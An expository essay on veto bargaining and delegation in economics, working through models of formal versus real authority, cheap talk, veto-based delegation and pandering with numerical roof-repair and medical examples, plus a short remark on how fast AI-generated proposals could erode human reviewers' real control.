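# Whether a veto holder can judge proposals from a far better-informed proposer

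## The power to refuse and actual control

In many institutions one party, the *proposer*, writes proposals, and another, the *veto holder*, can accept or refuse them but cannot amend them or put forward her own. Congress sends bills to a president who may veto them, a prosecutor picks the charges on which a jury convicts or acquits, and an estate agent recommends a house that the client may decline to bid for. If the veto holder refuses, the *status quo* stays in place, meaning whatever would have happened with no proposal. Economists call this veto bargaining, and the usual starting point is a 1978 paper by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal.

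Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, place the possible outcomes on a line. The status quo is at 0, the proposer's favourite point is 1, and the veto holder's is, say, 0.3. If everybody knows all this, as in Romer and Rosenthal's version, the proposer asks for 0.6. That is exactly as far from 0.3 as the status quo is, so the veto holder has no reason to refuse. Her veto protects her from anything worse than the status quo but gets her nothing better. A proposer who is unsure what she would refuse has to be more generous, and Kartik and colleagues find that under fairly broad conditions he does best to let her pick from a range.

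All of this assumes that the veto holder can see where a proposal lies on the line. Often she cannot, because the proposer has studied the matter for months and she has only an afternoon to read a summary. How much control does the right to refuse give her then?

### A patient who can refuse but not prescribe

In English medical law, the patient is a veto holder. In *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005), the Court of Appeal endorsed a sequence that the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, had put to it. The doctor decides which treatments would do the patient overall clinical good, offers her those, and explains their risks and benefits. She can accept one or refuse them all, for irrational reasons or for none. If she asks for a different treatment and the doctor concludes that it is not clinically indicated, he has no legal duty to provide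 it, but he should offer to arrange a second opinion. Troke (2025), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Medical Treatment Decisions*, compares the treatments on offer to a menu that the patient can choose from or reject but cannot set.

One apparent exception is that a doctor must normally continue artificial feeding for a competent patient who needs it to stay alive and wants it. But the judges in *Burke* traced this duty to the doctor's general obligation to care for the patient, not to her wish, which only underscores the duty.

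A veto holder's control can depend heavily on who chooses the options, because people can hardly hold out for an option they have never heard of. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a man of 39 who died of a cardiac arrest the day after a hospital sent him home. His cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, which some doctors would have prescribed, and his family argued that he would have taken them and lived. The court found no negligence, because a responsible body of medical opinion supported the cardiologist's view that the drugs were not a reasonable option for him. The judges gave the example of a doctor who reasonably rules out six of ten possible treatments. She must tell the patient about the other four but need not mention the six she ruled out.

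Suppose a surgeon proposes an operation on a patient's bad knee. The status quo is the knee as it is. *Bias* is the gap between what the surgeon wants and what the patient would want if she knew everything he knows. He might earn a fee for each operation, or he might, in good faith, care more about stiffness and less about the risk of infection than she does.

Some of what the specialist tells his patient is *hard information*, which she can verify once he shows it to her, such as a scan that any other specialist could read. The rest is *soft information*, which she can only take on trust, such as his feeling that patients like her do well.

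### Changing one's mind on evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how far the scan should change the patient's estimate. Suppose that of every 100 patients to whom surgeons propose this operation, 60 would gain from it and 40 would be worse off. Before she learns anything more, she should put the chance that the operation is good for her at 60%, which is her *prior*. Suppose also that a certain mark appears on the scans of 45 of the 60 who would gain and 10 of the 40 who would be worse off. If her scan has the mark, she is one of 55 patients, of whom 45 would gain, so her *posterior*, the probability after seeing the evidence, is 45/55, or 82%. If her scan doesn't have the mark, she is one of the other 45, of whom 15 would gain, so her posterior is 33%.

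Whether 82% is enough depends on the stakes. If a good result is worth 10 to her and a bad one is worth −30, the operation breaks even at a 75% chance of success (0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30), which is her *approval threshold*. She should therefore refuse on her prior alone but accept given the mark on the scan.

Her estimate changed because the mark appeared in 45 of 60 patients in one group and only 10 of 40 in the other. A mark that appeared at the same rate in both groups would leave her at 60%, however alarming it looked. Likewise, if the surgeon recommends the operation to all 100 patients, she learns nothing from his recommendation. She also can't expect evidence to move her estimate in only one direction, and if she is certain in advance that the scan will reassure her, she is misreading scans. Before the scan, she has a 55% chance of going up to 82% and a 45% chance of going down to 33%,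 which averages out to the 60% she began with.

### Four steps of a decision

Refusing a proposal is one step in a longer decision process. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide that process into four steps: initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing which go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring the performance of the people responsible and rewarding them accordingly). They call initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control. They argue that where managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive separate decision management from decision control. Auditors apply the same idea on a small scale when they recommend that the person who sends out bills should not also record payments.

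A veto holder acts at the ratification stage but can only accept or refuse a proposal, which is less power than Fama and Jensen's ratifier has to choose among initiatives. A company's board of directors can also hire, fire and set the pay of the top managers whose plans it ratifies. A patient has few options to choose from and can do little to monitor a doctor beyond changing to another one.

Organisations leave initiation to managers because managers have what Fama and Jensen call specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on to anyone else. But that also makes it hard for the ratifier to learn what she needs to know to ratify well. Fama and Jensen expect boards to cope by seating several top managers, who can report on one another, and by asking lower-level managers about their superiors. Much of their evidence is that separate ratification is found in corporations, partnerships,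 mutual funds and charities, and has lasted. This suggests that the arrangement is worthwhile, but it shows little about how well the ratifiers judge.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model how someone can keep the right to decide (*formal authority*) but lose effective control over decisions (*real authority*). A principal (she) has formal authority over which project to carry out, and an agent (he) looks for projects on her behalf. There are at least three possible projects, and at first they all look alike to both parties. Doing nothing gives each party a payoff of zero, and at least one project is bad enough for each of them that neither would want to pick at random.

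The agent then studies the projects. With probability *e* he learns exactly what each one is worth to him and to the principal, and otherwise he learns nothing. The principal does the same with probability *E*. Raising either probability takes effort. The agent chooses what to report, and the principal decides.

Her best project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that to her on average, so α measures how closely their interests agree, and a low α means a large bias. With probability *E* she is informed and takes her own best project. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* she is ignorant and he is informed, so he proposes his favourite and she approves it. In the remaining cases nobody knows anything and nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort she can therefore expect

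*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

With *B* = 100, *e* = 0.9 and α = 0.6, she gets 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 60 = 63.2 if she studies enough to be informed one time in five, and 0.9 × 60 = 54 if she never studies. In the first case, she holds the formal right to decide in all 100 of 100 decisions, but her own choice prevails in 20. The agent's choice prevails in 72, and the other 8 yield nothing.

She would prefer to be informed, but when she knows nothing, approving the agent's proposal is her best option. It gives her 60 on average, because the agent knows which projects are terrible and his interests overlap with hers. Refusing gives her zero, and if she chose a project herself without knowing which are terrible, she would run a serious risk of picking one of them.

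This depends on an assumption, which Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote, that the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both parties favour the same project. With α = 0.6, blind approval brings her 100 six times in ten and zero the other four. If the zero were instead a loss of 200, blind approval would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and she should refuse any project she has not studied. If the agent's information is hard, she can do better by making him prove that his project is not one of the harmful ones and approving only then. An ignorant principal becomes a *rubber stamp*, someone who almost never refuses, only if she also believes that the proposals she receives are on average worth having.

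The principal in this model has a power the patient lacks. Once informed, she can drop the agent's proposal and carry out the project she likes best. A pure veto holder can only accept or refuse what he proposes, even if she finds out everything. Suppose again that the projects she doesn't want are worth zero to her. Refusing them also brings zero, so she gets 54 whether she investigates everything or nothing. If each unwanted project is instead worth −50 to her, and the agent still proposes the same things, approving without investigating is worth 0.9 × (60 − 20) = 36 and full information is worth 54. The difference of 18 is the expected loss she avoids by refusing. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, study a principal who can likewise only approve or drop the one idea an agent brings her. There too, her gain from investigating is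 the expected loss from the ideas she would drop.

### What moves control to the proposer

In Aghion and Tirole's version, each extra unit of *E* is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to the principal, which is 46 with the numbers above. If α rises to 0.9, this value falls to 19. The principal therefore has less reason to check an agent who seems more able and trustworthy.

Her checking can also make him work less, since he gains less from finding a good project if she is likely to overrule him. The figure of 63.2 holds only if his *e* stays at 0.9. If her looking one time in five lowered *e* below about 0.71, she would do worse than the 54 she got by never looking, even before counting her own effort, and so would have good reason to stay ignorant.

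Orzach and Quist dispute how general this is. They argue that the veto holder's scrutiny can motivate the agent if it weeds out ideas that would have hurt him too. Their example is Apple, where Steve Jobs once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one, and designers often described his interventions as motivating. This is an anecdote, but the logic is sound when the two sides want nearly the same thing.

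Aghion and Tirole go on to list conditions that increase the agent's real authority while formal authority stays where it was:

- Overload. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. Aghion and Tirole show that some overload can even suit her, since a boss with no spare time can credibly promise not to meddle.
- Urgency. The sooner a project loses its value, the shorter her investigation, and if α is high enough she approves without checking at all. They mention outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the thesis arrives and then have little choice but to accept it.
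- Reputation. A principal who will deal with many agents may decide to overrule them only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she holds back by choice.
- Performance measurement. Pay tied to results makes the agent work harder and gives her less reason to watch him.
- Several principals. When they share the gains, each may leave the looking to the others. When their interests conflict the effect can reverse, since each has more reason to investigate and one of them may well refuse.

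AI systems that draft plans, code and rules create both overload and urgency, because they can produce proposals far faster than the people who must approve them can read. People could then keep every formal right but lose most of their control, which is the worry behind what some writers call gradual disempowerment. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, however, Athey, Bryan and Gans find that a principal who needs a human agent to keep making an effort is more likely to leave him the decision and to invest less in making the AI reliable.

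People do not always behave as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had participants play a game of delegating authority, and many kept it even though handing it over would have earned them more. Those in control put in more effort than was worthwhile, and a large share of subordinates put in too little. Some holders of formal authority therefore probably examine proposals more carefully than the model's principal would, but their willingness does not help much if they lack the time.

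Real authority is hard to measure outside the laboratory. Counting how often principals overrule their agents gives an ambiguous result because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, an agent who expects a refusal may never propose the project. A veto holder who refuses almost nothing may be unable to judge proposals, or she may judge them so well that nobody sends her bad ones.

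## What a recommendation tells someone who can only say yes or no

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal approves her agent's project because his projects benefit her on average. She learns nothing from the proposal itself. Outside that model, a veto holder can often infer some of what the proposer knows from what he proposes. A builder who recommends replacing three roof tiles probably hasn't found a rotten roof, since he would earn more from a bigger job.

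Economists call advice *cheap talk* when giving it has no direct consequences for the adviser and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a biased adviser can convey this way. In their model, a sender observes a number, the *state*, and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes whatever action she likes. In an equilibrium, neither party could gain by behaving differently, and the receiver's beliefs fit what the sender does. Crawford and Sobel found that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in, so his advice is true but vague.

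### Why vague advice can be honest

Suppose the state is the amount of work a roof needs, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The owner wants to buy that much work. The builder wants her to buy 0.1 more, so his bias is 0.1. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount of work done and the amount that person wanted.

If the veto holder took the proposer's reports at face value, he would add 0.1 to each. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on. She therefore can't rely on any exact figure he reports.

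Suppose instead that he tells her only whether the damage is light or heavy, with the cut at some point *c*. If he says "light", all she knows is that the state lies between 0 and *c*, so she does best to buy the middle amount, *c*/2. If he says "heavy", she buys (1 + *c*)/2. The cut is stable only if a builder who finds exactly *c* doesn't care which word he uses. His favourite amount there, *c* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

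*c* + 0.1 = ½[*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + 0.25, which gives *c* = 0.3.

So she buys 0.15 when he says "light" and 0.65 when he says "heavy". A builder who finds damage of 0.2 would like to sell her 0.3. He can exaggerate only by saying "heavy", and she would then buy 0.65. That is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so he truthfully says "light".

The "light" interval is 0.3 long and the "heavy" one is 0.7. Advice that goes against the builder's bias can be more precise because he has less reason to give it falsely. Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here, so three intervals don't fit between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two don't fit, and the owner learns nothing.

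Within an interval of length *L*, her average squared error is *L*²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability *L*, so her average loss is 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or about 0.031. Without any advice she would always buy 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083. But if she let the builder decide, he would do 0.1 too much work every time, and she would lose only 0.01.

With a bias of 0.1, handing over the decision gives her about a third of the loss she would have from listening and then deciding for herself. Handing over is better at any bias where the talk has two intervals, because her loss is then the square of the bias, while listening adds 1/48 to that. Even when the bias is too large for any useful talk, she does better by handing over the decision than by guessing, as long as the bias is below about 0.29.

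### Taking away her other options

Now suppose the owner can only accept the builder's quote or refuse it, and refusing leaves the roof as it is, a status quo of 0. She can do much better under this restriction than when she could buy any amount she liked, because she can no longer buy somewhat less than the builder quotes, so the builder has less reason to inflate the quote.

If he always quotes his favourite amount, she can work out the state by subtracting 0.1. Accepting gives her 0.1 more work than she wants, while refusing leaves her short by the whole of the state. She therefore prefers his quote whenever the state is above 0.1, which is nine times in ten, and would veto it only when the roof needs almost nothing.

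That small region makes the quotes just above it less reliable. A builder who finds damage of 0.05 would like to quote 0.15, but she would refuse because she has worked out that doing nothing suits her better. If she accepts quotes of 0.2 and above, he quotes 0.2 instead, and so does every other builder who finds damage below 0.1. Then a quote of 0.2 usually means a nearly sound roof, and she should refuse it too. A builder whose findings would otherwise lead him to quote 0.2 now has to quote something else.

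Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, worked out every way in which this can settle down. Each equilibrium divides the states into pooling intervals, where the proposer makes the same proposal whatever he has seen, and separating intervals, where he proposes exactly his favourite and so gives the state away. With a bias of 0.1 and a status quo of 0, their most informative equilibrium looks like this:

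- If the damage is below 0.1, the builder quotes 0.1.
- If it is between 0.1 and 0.2, he quotes 0.3.
- If it is above 0.2, he quotes the damage plus 0.1, and the owner can infer the damage exactly.

She accepts all of these, though only just in the first two cases. She infers from a quote of 0.3, made for the second band, that the damage averages 0.15, exactly halfway between doing nothing and doing 0.3. If some builders also quoted 0.3 for lighter damage, she would refuse. Her average loss is 0.0107, about a third of what it was when she could choose any amount.

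She never refuses anything in this equilibrium, but her veto still changes what the builder does. He never quotes an amount between 0.1 and 0.3 because he expects that she would refuse it. An observer who only counted refusals would wrongly conclude that her veto has no effect.

The range of damage that a quote doesn't reveal precisely shifts with the status quo. Suppose a maintenance contract already provides 0.5 of work if she refuses. A builder who finds damage below 0.4 or above 0.8 quotes exactly what he wants, because 0.5 is far enough from what the roof needs that she will accept his quote. Between those levels, Lubensky and Schmidbauer's formula gives three pools. He leaves the contract as it is for damage between 0.4 and 0.5, quotes 0.7 for damage between 0.5 and 0.7, and quotes 0.9 for damage between 0.7 and 0.8. This band is four times as wide as the bias. She therefore learns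 least from a proposal when the status quo is about right, which is also when she most needs to know whether to refuse.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply the model to a doctor who earns a margin on each unit of treatment and a patient who pays part of the price. Patients with mild illnesses go untreated. The rest get either one standard intermediate treatment or one from a range of large treatments, with a gap between the two. A doctor whose preferred treatment falls in the gap has to overstate or understate the illness. On average, the patient gets slightly more treatment than if she had let the doctor decide alone. Insurance that lowers her price at the point of treatment brings her preferences closer to the doctor's, and diagnoses become more exact while the average amount of treatment stays the same.

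By their own formula, the information the patient loses hurts her at most about a third as much as the overtreatment does for biases in the range they allow, although they argue that it can hurt her more.

Each of these results holds in one of many possible equilibria. Two earlier models of votes in Congress on bills that members could not amend reached opposite conclusions about the value of a veto because they relied on different equilibria. Lubensky and Schmidbauer follow a common convention in favouring the most informative equilibrium, but they acknowledge that a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and colleagues gave some support to a simpler and coarser one.

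### Is the veto worth keeping?

Letting the builder decide costs the owner 0.0100, and keeping the veto costs her 0.0107. The veto makes her slightly worse off.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found this to be typical in his setting, where a principal does better to hand over the decision than to keep a veto unless the two sides' interests conflict severely. In the builder's case, the veto helps the owner when the damage is below 0.1, because he quotes 0.1 where he would otherwise have done up to 0.2. Those roofs' contribution to her total loss falls from 0.0010 to 0.0003. But when the damage is between 0.1 and 0.2, he quotes 0.3 to get past her veto, and the contribution from these roofs rises from 0.0010 to 0.0023. Above 0.2 the veto makes no difference.

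Dessein's result assumes that the bias is the same in every state, the states are equally likely, and the status quo is fixed and not too high. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, restates the last condition as a bias of at most a third of the distance between the status quo and the top of the range. With a bias of 0.1, that covers any status quo up to 0.7. Above that, the veto can be better if the principal isn't too averse to risk.

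Lubensky and Schmidbauer strengthened Dessein's case by proving that no veto equilibrium is more informative than the one he used. But the most informative equilibrium isn't always the best one for the veto holder. In a footnote they describe another that leaves her exactly as well off as full delegation would, because she also refuses everything above a ceiling. In the roof example with a status quo of 0, a ceiling of 0.9 would reduce her loss to 0.0093, which beats delegation. The ceiling is hard to take seriously, though, because to refuse a quote of 0.95 and leave the roof as it is, she would have to believe that the damage was below 0.475, and a builder who wants only 0.1 too much would never quote 0.95 for such a roof.

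Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion from Dessein. His examples are managers who need approval for an investment, and school districts in Oregon and New York that must put their spending proposals to the voters. In his model, the veto is better than delegation for any feasible difference in preferences if it leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals he would otherwise have carried out, and if such proposals are common enough.

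Marino and Mylovanov both suggested that they disagreed with Dessein because of the status quo. Lubensky and Schmidbauer argue that what matters is how likely the different states are, and the roof example supports them. Suppose the status quo stays at 0 and the states stay evenly spread within each band, but roofs with damage below 0.1 are more than twice as common as roofs with damage between 0.1 and 0.2. Both parties behave exactly as before, but the owner now does better with a veto than by delegating, so someone whose roof is very probably sound should keep the right to refuse.

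It also matters that Dessein's proposer wants only 0.1 more than the owner does and would dislike doing 0.5 more. In Chiba and Leong (2023), *Countervailing Conflicts of Interest in Delegation Games*, a city asks an outside adviser whether to build a bridge or a pool. The adviser's reputation gains if the project succeeds and he pays none of the cost, so he always wants to build something, however expensive. In that case, letting him decide is never the city's best arrangement.

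### Choosing the status quo

So far the status quo has been a given. Mylovanov's principal can choose it, and this makes the veto far more useful.

Suppose the maintenance contract provides 0.9 of work unless the owner approves a different quote. If the builder finds damage below 0.8, he quotes his favourite amount, and she accepts it because a quote that is 0.1 too high is still better for her than 0.9. If he finds damage above 0.8, he would like to do more than 0.9 of work, but she refuses any such quote and the contract applies, so the work never exceeds 0.9. To refuse a quote of 0.95, for example, she only has to believe that the builder has found damage of about 0.9, which is plausible.

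Her average loss is now 0.0087. No rule that only fixes which amounts the builder may choose would do better for her. The ceiling limits him only on the worst roofs, where he would otherwise choose more than 0.9, and on all other roofs she gets the full benefit of what he knows. The table gives her average loss under each arrangement, with a second column for a builder who is twice as biased.

| Arrangement | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.2 |
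|---|---|---|
| She decides without advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| She decides after hearing his advice | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| She has a veto, with a status quo of 0 | 0.0107 | 0.0453 |
| He decides | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| She has a veto, with the best status quo (0.9 or 0.8) | 0.0087 | 0.0293 |

Mylovanov proves a more general result, which he calls the Veto-Power Principle. A principal with a veto and a suitable status quo can get any outcome that she could get by committing in advance to a list of permitted decisions. This holds as long as the agent isn't biased upwards in low states and downwards in high ones. If he is, she can't get the outcomes of some lists this way, though her best arrangement is still available in Mylovanov's example of such an agent.

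The principle holds only under strong conditions. The principal must be able to set the status quo, and she must get only that if she refuses. If refusing also let her impose other moderate amounts, she would use them to cut the builder's quotes, and he would go back to being vague. There may be other equilibria with the same status quo in which she does worse, although Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that Mylovanov's equilibrium is the best for both sides in the evenly spread case.

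Organisations can sometimes meet these demands. Mylovanov cites an American appropriation act that gave a border-control system 340 million dollars but withheld 160 million until congressional committees approved a spending plan. The patient with the bad knee can't meet them, because if she refuses the operation her knee stays as it is, and she can't choose how bad it is.

### A very bad status quo

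Suppose the owner would be worse off leaving the roof alone than having a sound roof and paying for 0.1 of needless work. On the same scale, that puts the status quo at −0.1 or lower. She now prefers the builder's favourite quote to refusal, however much damage there is. He has no reason to disguise the damage, so she can infer from each quote exactly how much he found. The quotes are at their most informative in this case, but the information doesn't change her decision, because she would accept his quote anyway.

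How much she loses this way depends on the bias. With a bias of 0.1 she loses 0.01, the same as under full delegation. If the bias were 0.5 and the status quo −0.5, she would still accept everything and would lose 0.25 on average. That is three times what she would lose by picking 0.5 blindly, but she can't do that because she can only accept or reject proposals.

Things are worse if the builder wants as much as he can get, whatever he thinks the roof needs. His quotes then carry no information, and an owner who knows only that the damage is somewhere between 0 and 1 would rather accept any quote below 2 than keep a status quo of −1. The builder can ask for more when the status quo is lower.

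Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, show how a veto holder might still get information from such a proposer. In their example, an adviser always prefers an aggressive policy to a mild one and a mild one to no change. The two policies are equally likely to be the one that suits the circumstances, and only the adviser knows which does. The policy maker gains 1 from the suitable policy, loses 3 from the unsuitable one and gets 0 from no change. Without the adviser's information, she would change nothing.

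Suppose she commits to approving every mild proposal and a random half of the aggressive ones. The adviser values the mild policy at 1 and the aggressive one at 2, so proposing either is worth 1 to him on average, and he loses nothing by proposing the policy that fits. If he does, she gains ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ on average.

This commitment is hard to keep. Once he has proposed the aggressive policy and she believes it fits, she will want to approve it every time. If he expects her to give in, he will always propose it, and she will again learn nothing from his proposals. Few boards or patients could keep refusing half the proposals they believe are good.

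### An unknown bias

The owner in the roof example knows that the builder wants exactly 0.1 too much. A real owner might suspect that some builders are honest and others aren't, without knowing which kind she has hired. As Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) report in *Noisy talk*, Morgan and Stocken adapted Crawford and Sobel's model to this case in 2003. They found equilibria in which senders who share the receiver's preferences can report low states exactly. This is probably because a sender with an upward bias would not want the owner to act on a low report, so she can believe one. High reports come from both kinds of sender, so she has to discount them all, including the honest ones.

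Morgan and Stocken's receiver can choose any action. An owner with only a veto can use the same reasoning to trust a small quote, but a large one is harder to decide on because she can only accept or reject the whole job.

In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) calculate how often such a veto holder would refuse when the proposer has picked his proposal from several that she can't see. In their main example, she has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate his proposal. She accepts only 34% of his proposals, although 84% would benefit both of them. When she can't evaluate a proposal, she approves it about one time in six. She is right to be this cautious, because if she approved more readily, he would more often propose things that help only him.

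The proposer may be just as unsure about the veto holder. In a 1989 model by Matthews, summarised by Kartik and colleagues, she knows her own preferences but he doesn't, and she can send him a non-binding message before he makes his proposal. In one equilibrium, she either signals that she will accept his favourite proposal or threatens to veto it, and he responds to a threat by offering a compromise. Some veto holders who make the threat accept the compromise, but those who like the status quo best refuse it too. Her message gets her a better proposal, but some of his proposals fail because he can't tell how far he has to move.

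## Proposals chosen because they will be approved

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that a veto holder's power to refuse can distort the proposer's choice of project even when the two agree completely about which project is better and disagree only about the status quo. A university department and its dean might agree on which of two candidates is stronger, but the department would rather hire either candidate than nobody, while the dean has other uses for the salary.

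### Why the agent recommends the worse project

In Che and colleagues' example, project one is worth either 1 or 7, project two is worth either 4 or 6, and all four combinations are equally likely. Only the agent knows the values. He recommends one project to the veto holder, who can't check what he says about it. They both get the value of whichever project goes ahead. If she refuses, she gets the value of the status quo, say 5.2, and he gets nothing.

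If he always recommended the better project, he would recommend project one whenever it was worth 7, and she would accept. Whenever project one was worth 1, he would recommend project two, which would then be worth 5 on average. She would refuse, because 5 is less than 5.2. Being honest would get him nothing in those cases, so he would do better to recommend project one and get the 1. But if he always did that, project one would be worth only 4 on average when he recommended it, and she would refuse that too.

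They can avoid this problem if he recommends the worse project only some of the time. For example, say there are 12 decisions, three for each combination of values. When project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 6, he always recommends project two. When they are worth 1 and 4, he recommends project one in one case out of three. He therefore recommends project two five times, three when it is worth 6 and two when it is worth 4. Its average value is 26/5 = 5.2, which is now just enough for her to accept it. He recommends project one seven times, six when it is worth 7 and one when it is worth 1. Its average value is 6.14, so she always accepts it.

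When the values are 1 and 4, he will mix his recommendations like this only if both are worth the same to him. Recommending project one brings him 1 for certain, and recommending project two brings him 4 if she accepts it, so she must accept project two a quarter of the time. When project two is worth 6, a quarter chance of it is worth 1.5 to him, so he recommends it honestly.

| Project one | Project two | He recommends | She gets, on average |
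|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | One | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | One | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | Two | 5.4 |
| 1 | 4 | Two (⅔ of the time) or one (⅓) | 3.6 |

Her overall average is 5.75, but it would be 6 if he always recommended the better project and she always accepted. The whole difference comes from the one decision in twelve where she gets a project worth 1 instead of one worth 4. Her refusals don't lower her average, because when he recommends project two, it is worth as much to her, on average, as the status quo. If she could check the value of whatever he recommended, he would have no reason to recommend the worse project, and she would average 6.3.

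Che and colleagues call the proposer's behaviour pandering. He wouldn't want to commit to stopping, because the veto holder would then refuse project two every time and his average would fall from 4.125 to 3.5.

### What makes a project look better

Project two is worth 5 on average and project one only 4. But when an honest agent ranks project one first, it is worth 7, while project two is worth 5 when he ranks it first. Che and colleagues therefore call project one "conditionally better-looking", and this is why the agent panders towards it.

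In the hiring example, the conditionally better-looking candidate might be the one from the more famous university. The department then recommends her rival only when he is clearly better, and passes him over when he is only slightly better. If it recommended him in those cases too, the dean might never approve him.

A project's chance of approval also depends on the alternative project. In another of Che and colleagues' examples, project two is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and project one anything from *v* to 1 + *v*. The veto holder will accept an honest recommendation of project two as long as the status quo is worth no more than (2 + *v*)/3. If *v* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, this limit rises from 0.7 to 0.8, because being better than a stronger alternative is better evidence of project two's quality.

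For the same reason, an agent never gains by hiding a project that he can prove he has. If he had only one of the two projects in the main example, he would recommend it whatever it was worth. She would learn nothing from his recommendation and would prefer 5.2 to the project's average value of 4 or 5. A board that sees only one option is in her position.

### How a better status quo can hurt her

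Suppose the status quo improves from 5.2 to 5.4. The veto holder will now refuse project two every time unless the agent recommends it less often when it is worth only 4. He therefore recommends project one in 57% of those cases instead of 33%, and her average payoff falls from 5.75 to 5.57. At a status quo of 5.5, he recommends project one in two-thirds of those cases, and she averages 5.5, no more than if she had ignored him. Above 5.5, no amount of pandering can make both projects acceptable, and she refuses everything.

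With a status quo of 5 or less, she accepts every recommendation and gets 6 on average. She would therefore gain 0.25 on average by lowering her own status quo from 5.2 to 5. Che and colleagues compare this to burning one's ships. They also suggest, without modelling it, that competition between agents could make pandering worse, because each rival's project acts like a better status quo.

### Promising to approve

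She could also get 6 by promising to approve whatever the agent recommends. She gains from this for any status quo between 5 and 6. More generally, Che and colleagues prove that when the two sides agree on the ranking and the agent would pander, she does better to hand over the decision than to listen and then decide. They conclude that she should first ask for all the hard information, then either let him choose or keep the status quo. In their view, this helps to explain why organisations hand out budgets without conditions.

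She does slightly better with a more precise promise. If she commits to always approving project one and approving project two a quarter of the time, he gains nothing by pandering, and she gets 6.075. (Che and colleagues give 6.6 for this rule, but that is right only if the status quo is also worth 6.6.) Like the promise in Hu and Lei's example, this one is hard to keep, because she will want to refuse project two every time.

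Instead of promising, she can give the decision to a deputy who values the status quo more than the agent does but less than she does. A deputy who values it at 4.9 would approve an honest recommendation of either project, which again gives her 6. Che and colleagues think that middle managers often have such preferences.

When the projects can take any value within a range, the principal does best with a deputy who sometimes refuses. If he starts refusing project two very occasionally, each refusal benefits her, because the project is on average worth less to her than the status quo. The agent responds by misreporting only when the two projects are almost equally good, so she loses very little. Under mild conditions, no other arrangement without payments is better for her.

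### An agent with a favourite project

All of this advice assumes that the two sides rank the projects the same way. In the example, a moderate commission on project one would do no harm. If project one were worth three times as much to the agent as to her, he would still prefer project two when the values were 1 and 4. She would accept project two three-quarters of the time instead of a quarter, but he would pander as often as before and she would still get 5.75.

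If his commission were so large that he wanted project one whatever it was worth, automatic approval would give her project one every time, for an average of 4, and she would do better to refuse everything. Che and colleagues acknowledge that full delegation becomes less attractive once the two sides disagree about the projects themselves. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) includes a proof that a principal who delegates can do worse as her agent learns more.

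She could instead limit which projects he may choose. *Simple Delegated Choice* (2024) shows that if the projects' values are independent, a cut-off rule for which ones to allow gets her at least a third of what the best possible rule would. This guarantee does not hold if he has other options that she can't forbid.

### Pandering in the laboratory

The veto holder can refuse project two exactly three-quarters of the time without choosing at random. If she alone knows what the status quo is worth, she refuses the project when the status quo is good and accepts it when the status quo is bad. To the agent, her decision looks random.

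In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh had 80 students at Indiana University play a game of this kind. A consultant recommended one of two projects to a client. One project was good and the other worthless, and only the consultant knew which. The client also had an alternative whose value only she knew. The consultant earned $8 if the client chose either project and nothing if she took the alternative.

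When either project, if good, was worth $10 to the client, consultants falsely recommended the first project in 11% of the cases where the second was the good one. In another version, a good second project was worth only $5, and this rate rose to 62%, while consultants falsely recommended the second project only 3% of the time. Clients accepted 58% of recommendations of the first project, down from 81%.

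This is good evidence that people slant their advice towards what a client already favours, but it tests only part of Che and colleagues' theory. The consultants lost nothing when a client chose the worthless project, whereas the agent in their theory shares the loss and would presumably pander less. There were also only four independent groups of students, and all of them played this version last, after one that rewarded lying.

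In that earlier version, half of the consultants earned more for selling the first project, and clients couldn't tell which half. Even consultants who earned the same from both projects recommended the second in 51% of the cases where the first was the good one. These consultants had found that clients distrusted recommendations of the first project, so they recommended the one that was easier to sell. Clients don't seem to have fully allowed for this, since they accepted 72% of recommendations of the second project when accepting 66% would have been best for them.

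### Menus for a veto holder who keeps her preferences private

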